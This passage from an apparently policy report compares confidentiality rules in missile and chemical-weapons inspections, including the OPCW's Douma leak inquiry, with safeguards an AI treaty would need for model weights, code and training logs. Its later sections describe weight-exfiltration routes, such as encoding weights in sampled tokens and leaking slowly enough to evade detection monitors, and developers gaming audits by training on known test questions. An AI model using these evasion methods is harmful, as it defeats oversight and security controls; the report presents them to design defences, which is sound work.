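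The rules are not entirely clear on what happens if the state objects. The Policy requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent, but says a state may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations. Elsewhere the Policy says that a release without the state's consent needs a decision by the Executive Council or the full conference of members, which would make little sense if the state had a veto. The Confidentiality Annex also allows releases that the Convention strictly needs, separately from those to which a state consents. The Council could therefore probably overrule a guilty state, though the state could still argue that its consent is required.

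### Why the missile treaties had no levels

The INF Treaty and New START had no comparable system. The main reason is probably that only the two rival governments held the missile inspection reports, and a Soviet classification marking on the American copy would not have stopped American intelligence from reading it. Each government could protect its copy from everyone else under its own secrecy laws.

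The kind of site matters too. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, a commentary on a draft agreement to strengthen the ban on biological weapons, compared the Chemical Weapons Convention with the 1996 treaty that bans nuclear test explosions. The test-ban treaty has similar basic rules on confidentiality but fewer of them, and they say this is because it doesn't monitor technology with both civilian and military uses. The test-ban treaty is also meant for the whole world, so the number of members can't be the only reason the OPCW's rules are longer.

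Missile inspectors mostly visited military bases, which had few commercial secrets to protect. At the private Hercules plant in Utah, the size rule kept them away from most of the company's other business.

An AI treaty would involve many commercial secrets, so it would need something like the OPCW's classification levels if an international body kept the records. Classification markings would protect very little if two rival governments inspected each other's developers.

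### How much is secret without good reason

The best evidence on over-classification dates from the 2003 Review Conference, where members noted that states had classified 85 per cent of the information they submitted to the Secretariat. They encouraged governments and the Secretariat to lower classification levels where possible to speed up the work.

The figure doesn't prove that too much was classified, because chemical companies have valuable processes to protect and the conference report gives no breakdown by level. But the incentives all favor classifying too much. Marking a document takes a government no effort, while the Secretariat has to log and guard it. The marking has no end date and spreads to any memo that draws on the document.

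In 2003 the OPCW had no rules for destroying old confidential records or lowering their levels over time. The current Policy provides for destruction with witnesses and a register, and encourages states to review old markings, though it still requires their consent to change them. The Director-General must report every year roughly how many confidential items the Secretariat handles. The report doesn't have to include a breakdown by level, which would show whether members had taken the conference's advice.

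Heavy classification could be justified if it made companies more willing to give inspectors access. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001), the American chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker complained that states were insisting on secrecy and restricting access as well. Governments were limiting which parts of a plant and which records inspectors could see. They had also won the right to keep any recording device that they claimed still held unrelated data. Before leaving, inspectors had to let officials copy everything in their notebooks, laptops and cameras. Tucker considered this a clear conflict with the Convention's promise that inspectors' records are inviolable, but in practice it settled the dispute over notebooks at the gate in the state's favour.

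Too much secrecy can also damage an organisation's reputation. Pearson and Sims objected to a clause in the biological weapons draft that would have required staff to get the Director-General's approval before giving interviews or publishing articles about the organisation's work. They feared the public would see the organisation as secretive and hardly notice its work for peace and security.

The OPCW's own rules are milder and let it publish general information about its work. But the public would not learn much more about individual countries if only the classification levels were lowered, because the OPCW does not publish even unclassified information from a member until that member agrees.

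## Secrecy after the inspection and what follows a leak

A classification marking protects a document only while the people who have read it keep its contents secret. Who can authorize them to disclose those contents depends on whom they were working for.

INF inspectors needed only their own government's permission to speak about their inspections, and they still needed it after they stopped being inspectors. The rule did not bind the government itself. Harahan's official history, which describes the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk, came out in 1993, while the inspections were still going on.

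New START restricted the governments too. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, each could publish data on its own weapons, but needed the other's agreement, reached in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, to publish what it had learned through the treaty. The treaty specifically required both to keep map coordinates, site diagrams and the identifiers on missiles and bombers secret unless the commission agreed otherwise. Neither needed agreement to publish the totals that the treaty limited. The US government could therefore announce Russia's total number of deployed warheads, but not how many its inspectors had counted on a particular missile.

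If American inspectors had found more warheads on a missile than the escort declared, the United States could have accused Russia in public, but it would have needed Russia's agreement to publish the inspection data behind the accusation. The rules covered only publication, so American intelligence analysts could still use the inspectors' findings in private. Now that the treaty has expired, it isn't clear that either government still needs the other's agreement to publish.

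OPCW inspectors owe a duty of confidentiality to the organisation and, through it, to the inspected state, and their own government can't release them from it. Under the OPCW Confidentiality Annex, they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A separate treaty rule forbids them to disclose confidential information even after they leave. It sets no time limit, so the duty continues after the agreement expires.

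A state gets 30 days' notice before office staff see its data, but it cannot veto their access. Publishing the data normally requires the state's consent. If a state sends an observer to a challenge inspection, it is responsible for the observer's silence and must make sure that its law penalizes leaks.

A company whose secret leaks can't expect compensation from the OPCW, because the Annex says the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Policy on Confidentiality mentions compensation only as something governments might settle in separate agreements.

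### How the OPCW investigates a leak

Part IX of the OPCW Policy distinguishes a breach from a violation. A breach is any unauthorised disclosure, regardless of intent or harm. A violation is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing is disclosed. An inspector who left a customer list on a train and got it back still sealed in its envelope would probably have committed a violation but not a breach.

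The Director-General must investigate any member government's allegation of a leak, such as a claim that a chemist in the Secretariat passed a company's process data to a competitor. The Director-General must also act without a complaint if the known facts support a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the rules. After a preliminary review, the Director-General either drops the case for lack of evidence or continues the investigation. If the case affects a member's interests, the Executive Council is told that an inquiry is under way.

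The investigators can collect documents, interview staff in confidence, consult the company through its government, and ask other governments how they have handled the information. Staff must provide the facts they know, but the investigators may not use coercion. During the investigation, the Director-General can take the chemist off certain work, cut off their access to files, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them.

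The Director-General then prepares two versions of the report. The full version goes to those directly involved, including the chemist and the government that complained. Any member can ask for the other version, which leaves out the confidential material to avoid spreading the leaked secret further. The Director-General has to state in the report how serious the breach was, taking into account whether it was deliberate, which obligations it broke, what damage it did and who gained from it. If the chemist did nothing wrong, the report should include that finding too.

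A serving employee faces the ordinary disciplinary rules and can appeal. For a former employee, the Director-General can impose a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, the loss of financial entitlements such as those in the staff Provident Fund, or any combination of these. The Director-General doesn't have to consult the Joint Disciplinary Committee first. These penalties would do little to deter a chemist whom a competitor had paid well.

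A leak by OPCW staff might lead to a prosecution. Staff are normally immune from national courts for what they do in their jobs, but the Director-General can waive the immunity if the breach was serious and caused damage, and an investigation has established who was responsible. A member state should then bring a case. However, each government decides whether its own law applies, and if the person responsible has moved to one of the few countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW can only encourage that country to act.

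The Policy is weaker against states. A state that appears responsible for a leak must explain how it handled the information and take legal action at home, and the Director-General may ask the Executive Council to do more. Part IX lists no penalty for the state itself.

Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that in April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the Salisbury poisoning. He announced that the laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and suggested that this, rather than a Novichok, had poisoned the victims. A few days later, the OPCW had to reveal something about its own testing to correct this selective leak. It explained that the BZ came from a control sample, which it had used to check the laboratories' work.

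Al-Bab, a website that rejects claims that Syrian rebels staged chemical attacks, doesn't explain how Russia got the report. If the OPCW had supplied it in confidence, reading it out was a breach by a member. But Russia may have stolen it. The day before Lavrov spoke, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents in a car park next to the OPCW's headquarters, trying to break into its wifi. A rule about handling information received in confidence does little to stop a government from stealing it.

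### A commission without a case

A government that isn't satisfied with the Director-General's report can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) lists the members serving until April 2027, who include a Russian, a Chinese, an Iranian and a Briton. Members serve in a personal capacity, for at most three consecutive two-year terms.

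The Commission can hear a dispute between a member state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality, a confidentiality dispute that two member states choose to bring to it, or one referred by the full conference of members. It first tries mediation, normally through a committee with one person from each region. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Under the Policy, a decision is binding only if the dispute is between two states and they agree to be bound when they refer it. A state that blames the OPCW for a leak therefore can't force the organisation to accept the Commission's recommendations.

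The Commission seems never to have decided a dispute. In May 2016 the OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the Commission to resolve one since its creation in 1997. The Commission practises on invented cases, and its 2024 exercise covered conciliation and arbitration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). The lack of cases could mean that the OPCW keeps its secrets well. Governments may also prefer to complain in private, or see little point in a procedure that usually ends in a recommendation.

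The Director-General also reports to members on confidentiality every year. Under the Policy, the report should include any reported loss of confidential information, any alleged breach by the staff and what the Director-General did about it.

### The Douma documents

The main public test of these rules came from the OPCW's own inspectors. In April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force.

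In May 2019 a website run by the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed OPCW findings, published an internal OPCW document about two gas cylinders found in Douma. In it, the inspector Ian Henderson judged that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The mission's final report had not mentioned this assessment. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW suspended Henderson two days after the leak, when his contract was about to end, and escorted him out of the building.

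The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry in July 2019. Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* that the Deputy Director-General led it with two investigators from outside the organisation. The team interviewed 29 people and searched e-mail records. Its findings are in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and a second former inspector, Brendan Whelan, "Inspector B".

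According to the report, Henderson asked university professors for help with the assessment after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material. Investigators found documents and images on the drive that were classified Highly Protected, the top level, when he handed it over. He also sent the professors drafts from a private e-mail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

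Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018. According to the report, he kept discussing Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The report describes both men's breaches as deliberate, premeditated and serious, and states that neither cooperated with the inquiry.

After seven months, the investigators had established that both men mishandled secrets, but they didn't find enough evidence to say that either had sent the document to the website. The access logs and numbered copies that the OPCW uses for its most sensitive papers were probably little help in finding out who did, because Henderson had written the assessment without authorisation and shared drafts from a private account.

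In judging how serious the breaches were, the report emphasises the harm to the OPCW's reputation, since people had used the assessment to question its competence. Such harm counts under the Policy, which protects the Convention's credibility as well as members' secrets. But it differs from the loss of a company's recipe, and an organisation has an obvious interest in punishing disclosures that embarrass it. The Syrian government, on whose territory the mission had worked, was asking for more publicity. In April 2020 the Syrian Mission to the OPCW submitted questions about the inquiry in its *Note Verbal* (2020) and asked the Secretariat to publish them on its website.

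### The inspectors' answer

Whelan (2026) argues that the OPCW punished him for dissent. He says he wrote to Arias after the final report came out because it left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, who by his account had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. He also asked for a meeting and did not get one. He says Arias sent a letter in June 2019 that answered none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

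The letters became part of the case against Whelan. In *‘Highly Protected’*, an article that takes his side, Maté (2026) reports that the OPCW objected to two of them because they contained Highly Protected information from the toxicologists. The OPCW also confirmed that the final report did not include this information. Whether it should have is a scientific dispute. The OPCW's 2023 investigation relied on another toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms consistent with chlorine.

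The confidentiality charge makes more sense if it concerned how the information was sent rather than who received it. The Director-General decides who in the OPCW needs to know what, so it is hard to see Arias as an unauthorised reader. But a former employee was sending the information from outside the building, and unsafe handling is a violation even when the recipient is authorised.

Whelan has a similar answer about an e-mail he sent to two colleagues in August 2019. They had gone with him to meet the toxicologists, so they already knew what had been said. The inquiry's report mentions his approaches to staff that month but claims only that some of the people he contacted over the whole period had no need to know.

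His next actions are harder to defend. In October 2019, according to Al-Bab, he presented his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex", and from late November WikiLeaks published a series of ten documents. The Policy treats showing confidential papers to outsiders as a breach, whatever the motive. Arias told members that the two inspectors were not whistleblowers, but Part IX has no exception for whistleblowers, so the finding would have been the same if they were. The OPCW's published report doesn't discuss the Brussels meeting.

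Arias also argued that the two men were wrong because they had missed much of the evidence. Most of the analysis took place in the mission's last seven months, after both had stopped working on it. The Courage Foundation's *Additional background information regarding the OPCW FFM investigation* replies that the final report's bibliography adds nothing to the original draft's, which the foundation takes as a sign that there was no further scientific research. This reply is weak because a bibliography wouldn't list new interviews or laboratory results. The foundation, which organised the Brussels meeting, is more persuasive when it argues that later work couldn't excuse earlier misconduct, if there was any.

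### What the inquiry changed

The OPCW censured Whelan in 2020 and, by his account, barred him for life from working there again. The Confidentiality Commission couldn't help him, because only governments and the OPCW can be parties to the disputes it hears. He went instead to the Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, a United Nations agency. The Tribunal hears employment disputes at many international bodies.

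He won about six years after the inquiry began. According to Al-Bab, the judges ruled in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process when it decided to censure him, and awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had originally sought. Whelan and Maté report that the tribunal also told the OPCW to withdraw its decision. Whelan presents the ruling as a vindication of the inspectors' complaints about the Douma investigation. Al-Bab points out that the case was about disciplinary procedure and did not test those complaints. The inquiry's report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

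The OPCW had meanwhile promised to train all Secretariat staff in confidentiality and have them attest every year that they understood their obligations. Training helps people who are careless or confused, but the inquiry had concluded that the breaches were deliberate. The OPCW also began reviewing the Policy, its manual of procedures and its code of conduct, and compared its rules with those of six other international organisations. The Policy was last revised in 2017, so any changes since then must be in the lower-level rules.

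The OPCW imposed the sanctions months after the documents became public. A tribunal could tell it to withdraw its punishment of Whelan, but nobody could make the documents secret again. The threat of a sanction may deter the next inspector from leaking, but once a document is public, the OPCW can only punish whoever it can prove was responsible. In this case it could not prove who had published the assessment.

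How much that matters depends on what has leaked. The OPCW was able to argue back after the Douma leaks, but arguing would not help a company whose process diagram had reached a competitor.

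## Model weights as inspection records

A competitor who steals a process diagram still has to build the plant. It needs reactors, raw materials and chemists, and will probably spend a year or two making mistakes. The recording rules of the missile and chemical treaties all depend on this difference between having a record of something and having the thing itself.

Among the records used under the older treaties, a chemical sample comes closest to being the inspected item itself. A gram of nerve agent from a suspect tank is still nerve agent, but it is a tiny part of what the tank holds.

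A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and whoever has it can make a thousand more for the price of the drives. The developer might not notice the theft, because it still has its own file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work, and that almost nothing would stop the attacker from misusing them. Running a large model takes expensive computers, which would stop most criminals but not a government that sends inspectors.

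### How long it takes to copy a model

Developers rarely publish the size of their secret models, but anyone can download Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. According to NVIDIA, the weights are in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, for each number:

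2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and developers often keep a few parts of a model in a more precise format, which probably explains the difference.

The time needed to copy 1.56 terabytes depends on the connection:

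| Connection | Speed per second | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast link inside a data centre | 12.5 gigabytes | 2 minutes |
| Portable solid-state drive | 1 gigabyte | 26 minutes |
| Ordinary office network cable | 125 megabytes | 3.5 hours |
| Mobile phone upload | 2.5 megabytes | 7 days |

INF inspectors had 24 hours at a base, long enough for someone with a portable drive and access to the right machine to copy Kimi K3's weights about 55 times.

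Photographs and notes are far slower by comparison. If each character needs about 200 pixels to be legible, an escort using New START's 10-megapixel camera could capture 50,000 characters of weights in one picture of a screen. In a four-bit format, one character can stand for one parameter, so the whole model would take 56 million photographs, or about 18 years at one every ten seconds. An inspector copying the weights by hand at one character a second would need 89,000 years. A camera filming machine-readable patterns would be much faster, but somebody would first have to make the developer's computer display them.

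The rules on who holds the camera and who may read the notebook therefore hardly matter for weights, except when they protect a password or an encryption key. A typical key is 64 characters long, which fits on one line of a notebook, and a spy who already had an encrypted copy of the model could use it to decrypt the weights. The rules also matter more for methods of building models. RAND notes that a developer can centralise its weights on secured servers, while ideas about how to build a model leak through conversations and screens.

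### Rules that would give the model away

If an AI treaty copied the missile treaties' rule that each side gets one print of each photograph, and applied it to model weights, the developer would have to give a rival government a copy of its model at the end of every inspection.

The OPCW does not let confidential information leave a site until the state has a copy. This rule would not protect model weights, because the AI developer already has them and the danger comes from the inspectors' copy.

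The OPCW's protections for unrelated secrets wouldn't cover the weights either, because the weights would be the subject of the treaty. If AI inspectors made the final decision about what is relevant, as OPCW inspectors do, they could insist on taking the model.

Because inspectors' records are inviolable, an inspected state might have no right to search an inspector's laptop for secretly copied weights. An AI treaty would have to exclude copies of weights from this protection and let someone check for them.

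Classifying the weights as Highly Protected and storing them in The Hague would add some good precautions, such as the OPCW's rule that a second person must normally approve any copying. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a similar rule. *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorization for access to weights among the company's more than 100 security controls.

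An international body that stored several countries' models would be one of the most attractive targets in the world. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a target has to withstand. It is a draft standard for Security Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The OPCW designed its filing rules for customer lists and flow diagrams, and Russian agents have already tried to break into its wifi.

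The OPCW's numbered copies have an equivalent for weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden watermarks, small changes to the weights that let the owner recognise a stolen copy, and found them cheap and reasonably robust. If every authorised copy had a different watermark, the owner could tell which one had leaked, but the thief would still have the model.

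Keeping the weights at the site works much better and requires no new storage, because the developer's data centre already holds them. A second copy, even in a sealed container, would be one more file to guard.

### Devices, cables and drives

If the weights stay at the site, the most important inspection rules are those about what people carry in and out. New START's ban on using phones at the site is a good starting point. The OPCW's rules are less suitable because the inspected state has to admit any approved instrument, and one with enough memory could store a model's weights.

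A model's weights won't fit in a photograph but can fit on a camera's memory card, so the developer has more reason to worry about the card than about the photographs. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from rooms where people could reach the weights. It also requires two authorised people to be present at all times and a constant escort for visitors without the highest clearance. Even a camera operated by the host, as under New START, would need an exemption. If an AI treaty granted one, the memory card should stay at the site.

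The OPCW's rule on detachable parts would have to cover every drive and memory card that had been in the room, regardless of what was on it. The developer would also want to search the inspectors on their way out. The inspectors might want to search the developer's staff, who could be removing an undeclared model, but the Convention's rules for challenge inspections forbid searching them.

Equipment that inspectors leave behind is a bigger risk than equipment they carry in for a day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, which intercept the data passing between AI chips and check it against what the developer declared. The weights, or large parts of them, may travel over the same cables. How much the inspectors learn would depend on the taps' settings, as it did with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Baker and colleagues want both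 sides to vet the taps, and they list building suitable ones among the unsolved problems.

A less intrusive option is to measure only how much data passes and how fast. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, describes limits that could be checked this way, without anyone reading the data. Inspectors would learn less, but a device that records only these measurements has no copy of the weights to leak.

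### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, and developers have begun to use their size to prevent theft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal, suggested capping the total data that could leave a developer's servers. Even an attacker with full control of the servers would then be unable to get the weights out, while customers could still use the model. For Kimi K3, a cap of about 50 kilobytes a second would stretch the theft to a year while still allowing roughly 8,000 English words a second.

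When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing data, which it called preliminary. Unusual traffic triggers a block, and the company hopes eventually to lower the limits until a thief would have great difficulty copying the model weights before being caught.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and would put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy one building, with hardware that caps the outgoing data flow even if all the software fails. Anything too large for the cap would have to leave on encrypted physical media, which makes controlling drives at the door more important. They acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

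Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress model weights by a factor of 16 or more with little loss, so the weights' size protects them less than it seems.

A thief might also hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the likely candidates. A hijacked server could choose among those candidates so that its choices encode the weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed that a trusted second computer repeat the draws with the same question and random seed, and flag tokens that an honest server would be unlikely to have chosen. They tested this on open-weight models. For the largest, with about 30 billion parameters, they cut the share of the output that could carry stolen data to under 0.5 per cent.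 At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model may be out of date.

The check isn't perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently and sometimes disagree about a token even when nothing is wrong. A thief who leaks the weights slowly can hide the theft among those disagreements. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that combines evidence from many answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer contains a disagreement that rounding would rarely cause, and by a number below 1 if it doesn't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If nothing is wrong, the chance of that ever happening is at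 most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The paper allows another 1 in 200 for errors in calibrating the monitor, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

On four models, the monitor took a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch a thief who couldn't see the random numbers, and it raised no false alarms. A thief who could see them and stole only a few hundredths of a bit per token sometimes got through 250 answers unnoticed. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing Kimi K3's weights would take about 400 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

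These defences are aimed at spies who have broken into a network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who can walk in and plug in a USB drive, but an inspector is already inside the building. *CloakLM* (2026) addresses a slightly closer threat, an attacker who can read the chips' memory. It scatters the weights across that memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This could offer some protection against a treaty's monitoring equipment, although its designers had rented data centres in mind.

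Another approach is to limit physical access. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings with restricted entry and data links that work in only one direction. It says developers could build them now with proven technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let sensitive sites admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas and rely more on automated checks. The inspected state would welcome this, but the arrangement would depend on trust in the automated checks.

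For inspectors who are allowed in, a treaty could adapt New START's tape measure rule, setting the limit in bytes instead of metres. A hundred printed pages hold about 300 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of Kimi K3. If inspectors could take away only paper, up to an agreed number of pages, nobody would have to argue about whether they had a copy of the model.

### A hash in place of the file

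Inspectors don't need the weights themselves. They need answers to a few questions about them:

- Is this file the model that the state declared?
- Is the model in use the one that passed the required tests?
- If the state promised to retire a model, is this the one it is deleting?

All of these are questions of identity. Under New START, each missile had a permanent identifier that inspectors could compare with a list, and a hash can identify a file in the same way. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the first eight characters from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same result, and nobody can work back from the 64 characters to the file.

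Suppose a treaty requires tests before a developer releases a model. In March the developer's engineers compute the hash of the weights while the inspectors watch. This might take a quarter of an hour for a file the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The inspectors copy the hash's 64 characters into their report, and the escort signs it. The model passes its tests. In September another inspection team asks the engineers to hash the file in the data centre and compares the result with the report. If all 64 characters match, it is the same file, since the chance that a different one would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77. If somebody has changed even one weight, the new hash will look nothing like the old one.

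The older recording rules work well for a hash of the model weights. Each side can have a copy, the inspector can write it in a notebook, and a leak would do almost no harm. Someone who already has a file could hash it and check for a match, which would expose a developer who was secretly using a published model. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it, but must keep the number and be able to show it later.

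### What a matching hash leaves open

By watching the file being hashed in September, the inspectors can confirm that it is the one from March, but not that the developer is running it. An engineer could keep the tested model on a drive to show inspectors while customers used a different one.

The chips that run the model could close this gap by computing the hash themselves. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses processors with a protected area that the rest of the computer can't look into. This area hashes the weights when it loads them and signs the result with a key that never leaves it. It also signs hashes of the questions and answers, so a regulator can check that this model gave a particular answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, estimated that such checks were one to four years from being ready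 and warned that the same approach would be easier to fake without secure hardware.

The inspected state has the chips in its own building, where it could open one and try to extract the signing key. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect them against physical attack. The inspecting side might also distrust chips from the other side's manufacturers.

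A hash is also too strict to identify a banned or retired model. Anyone can change one weight to get a new hash and a model that behaves almost exactly as before. Converting the weights to a smaller format or adding a watermark for legitimate reasons changes the hash too. If a developer watermarked every copy differently, it would have to declare a separate hash for each.

A hash can't show that no copies of a deleted model remain. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, and a destroyed missile has no backup. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Inspectors could hash a file and watch an engineer delete it without knowing that a copy remained on a laptop.

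A hash also can't show that the tests were good. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied cryptographic audits that tie a developer to one private model, much as a hash does, and showed that a developer who knew the test questions beforehand could prepare the training data to suit them. One model passed a test that required 99 per cent accuracy, then scored about 30 per cent on new questions of the same kind. Of the nine published audit methods they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and its training data. In an inspection, the developer should therefore hand over the hash before seeing the questions.

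The hardest thing to learn from a hash is how the developer made the model, which matters if a treaty limits computing power for training. The 2025 survey suggests repeating part of the training and comparing the hash of the result with that of the declared weights. But the small rounding differences that make computers produce different tokens even when nobody is cheating can also occur in training. A single difference would change the hash, so the repeated training would have to match the original to the last bit.

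*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the developer produce a chain of fingerprints during training, committing itself at each step to the weights and data it used. An ordinary hash covers the data, but the fingerprint of the weights is partly geometric. A verifier can use it to link a saved copy of the model to the chain, presumably by checking for close as well as exact matches. Verifiers would challenge some of the steps. The developer would have to start the chain when training begins, because an inspector who arrives after training finds only the finished file.

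## Source code and training logs as inspection records

Inspectors who want to know how a developer made its model have to look at the training code and the log of the training run. These files are much smaller than the weights, and most of their contents would be useless to a thief. The valuable part may be a single idea or setting, which an inspector can memorise.

### A secret that fits in a sentence

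In 2022 the AI company DeepMind reported that developers, who mostly used extra computing power to make their models bigger, should have used more of it to train on more text. Its Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used about as much computing power. Engineers soon reduced the finding to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

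If DeepMind had kept this secret, an inspector checking a limit on computing power could have seen those two numbers in a settings file, remembered them without trying, and worked out the ratio later. The rival's developers could then have built better models with the chips they already had.

The precautions that protect weights would not have stopped this leak. Controlling who held the camera would not have helped, because there was nothing worth photographing. Banning phones and drives only stops people from carrying files, and limiting printed pages doesn't protect a rule that takes up less than one line. A hash of the settings file would have hidden the numbers, but the inspector could not have used it to learn how much computing the run used. DeepMind might never have learned of the leak, since a rival could plausibly have discovered the rule for itself.

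Device bans still protect code that is too long to memorise, such as the programs that keep thousands of chips working together. A rival who knows only the general idea may need months to write a working version.

### How courts let a competitor's side read source code

Patent courts deal with this problem regularly. A company that thinks a competitor's software infringes its patent usually needs someone to read the competitor's code. The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* is a model from the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, that the two sides in a lawsuit can adapt. Its optional clauses on source code cover formulas and revision histories as well as programs, so they would also cover a one-line training rule.

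| | Model court order | Closest treaty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A secured computer with no network connection, in a secured room at an agreed office | The most sensitive chemical papers may stay locked up at the plant |
| Devices | Readers may not copy code onto any device | New START bans personal electronics at the site; OPCW inspectors may use approved equipment |
| Watching | The owner may watch, but only to prevent copying | Escorts accompany the inspectors |
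| Copies | The owner prints limited parts on numbered pages, if the case reasonably needs them | OPCW inspectors take what they consider relevant and leave a copy |
| Storage | Readers lock up the printouts and may not scan them | The OPCW numbers copies of its most secret papers |
| Access record | The readers' side lists everyone who has seen the code | The OPCW logs access to each item |
| Secrecy label | The owner must justify it if the other side objects | A state needs no reason |
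| Disputes | A judge decides | Inspectors decide what is relevant; governments argue about the rest |

The order also limits who may read the code. Outside lawyers and independent experts may see it, but the company that hired them may not, and neither may its in-house lawyers. A guide for judges from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says that courts want to keep such information from the public and from the people who make a company's competitive decisions. OPCW inspectors are similarly independent of the governments that want the information.

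Only one clause deals with what people remember after reading the code. It bars them from helping to write or amend patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Otherwise, a lawyer who remembered how the competitor's program worked could word a patent to cover it, perhaps without meaning to.

An AI treaty could similarly bar former inspectors from working for AI developers for a time. Two years would probably be long enough for many training methods to go out of date. The bar would be harder to enforce than one on patent lawyers, because patent applications are public and usually name the lawyer, while a former inspector could advise a developer in private. It would be almost pointless if governments sent their own inspectors, as they did under the INF Treaty, because those governments would expect their inspectors to report everything they saw.

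The model order has no separate rule on notes, though its secrecy rules cover anything that readers extract from the code, including summaries and conversations. Some courts are stricter. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* lists orders that allow only handwritten notes, forbid readers to study the code outside the review room, or put a proctor there. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* describes a 2013 case in which the court made readers use an encrypted computer that Apple supplied, even for their notes, and banned phones, though Apple promised them a landline. OPCW inspectors could hardly accept such a computer, since the inspected state might be able to read what they typed.

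In *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc*, Apple wanted the court to presume that any printout of more than 30 pages was excessive (eDiscovery Law, 2014). It also proposed a total limit of 250 pages or 10 per cent of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected both numbers as arbitrary. A page limit would protect model weights, but five pages of code might contain the whole method, and 300 might contain only routine housekeeping.

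### Which log entries show how much computing a run used

With the right entries from a training log, an inspector can easily calculate how much computing a run used. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For Chinchilla, the estimate is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives 5.76 × 10^23.

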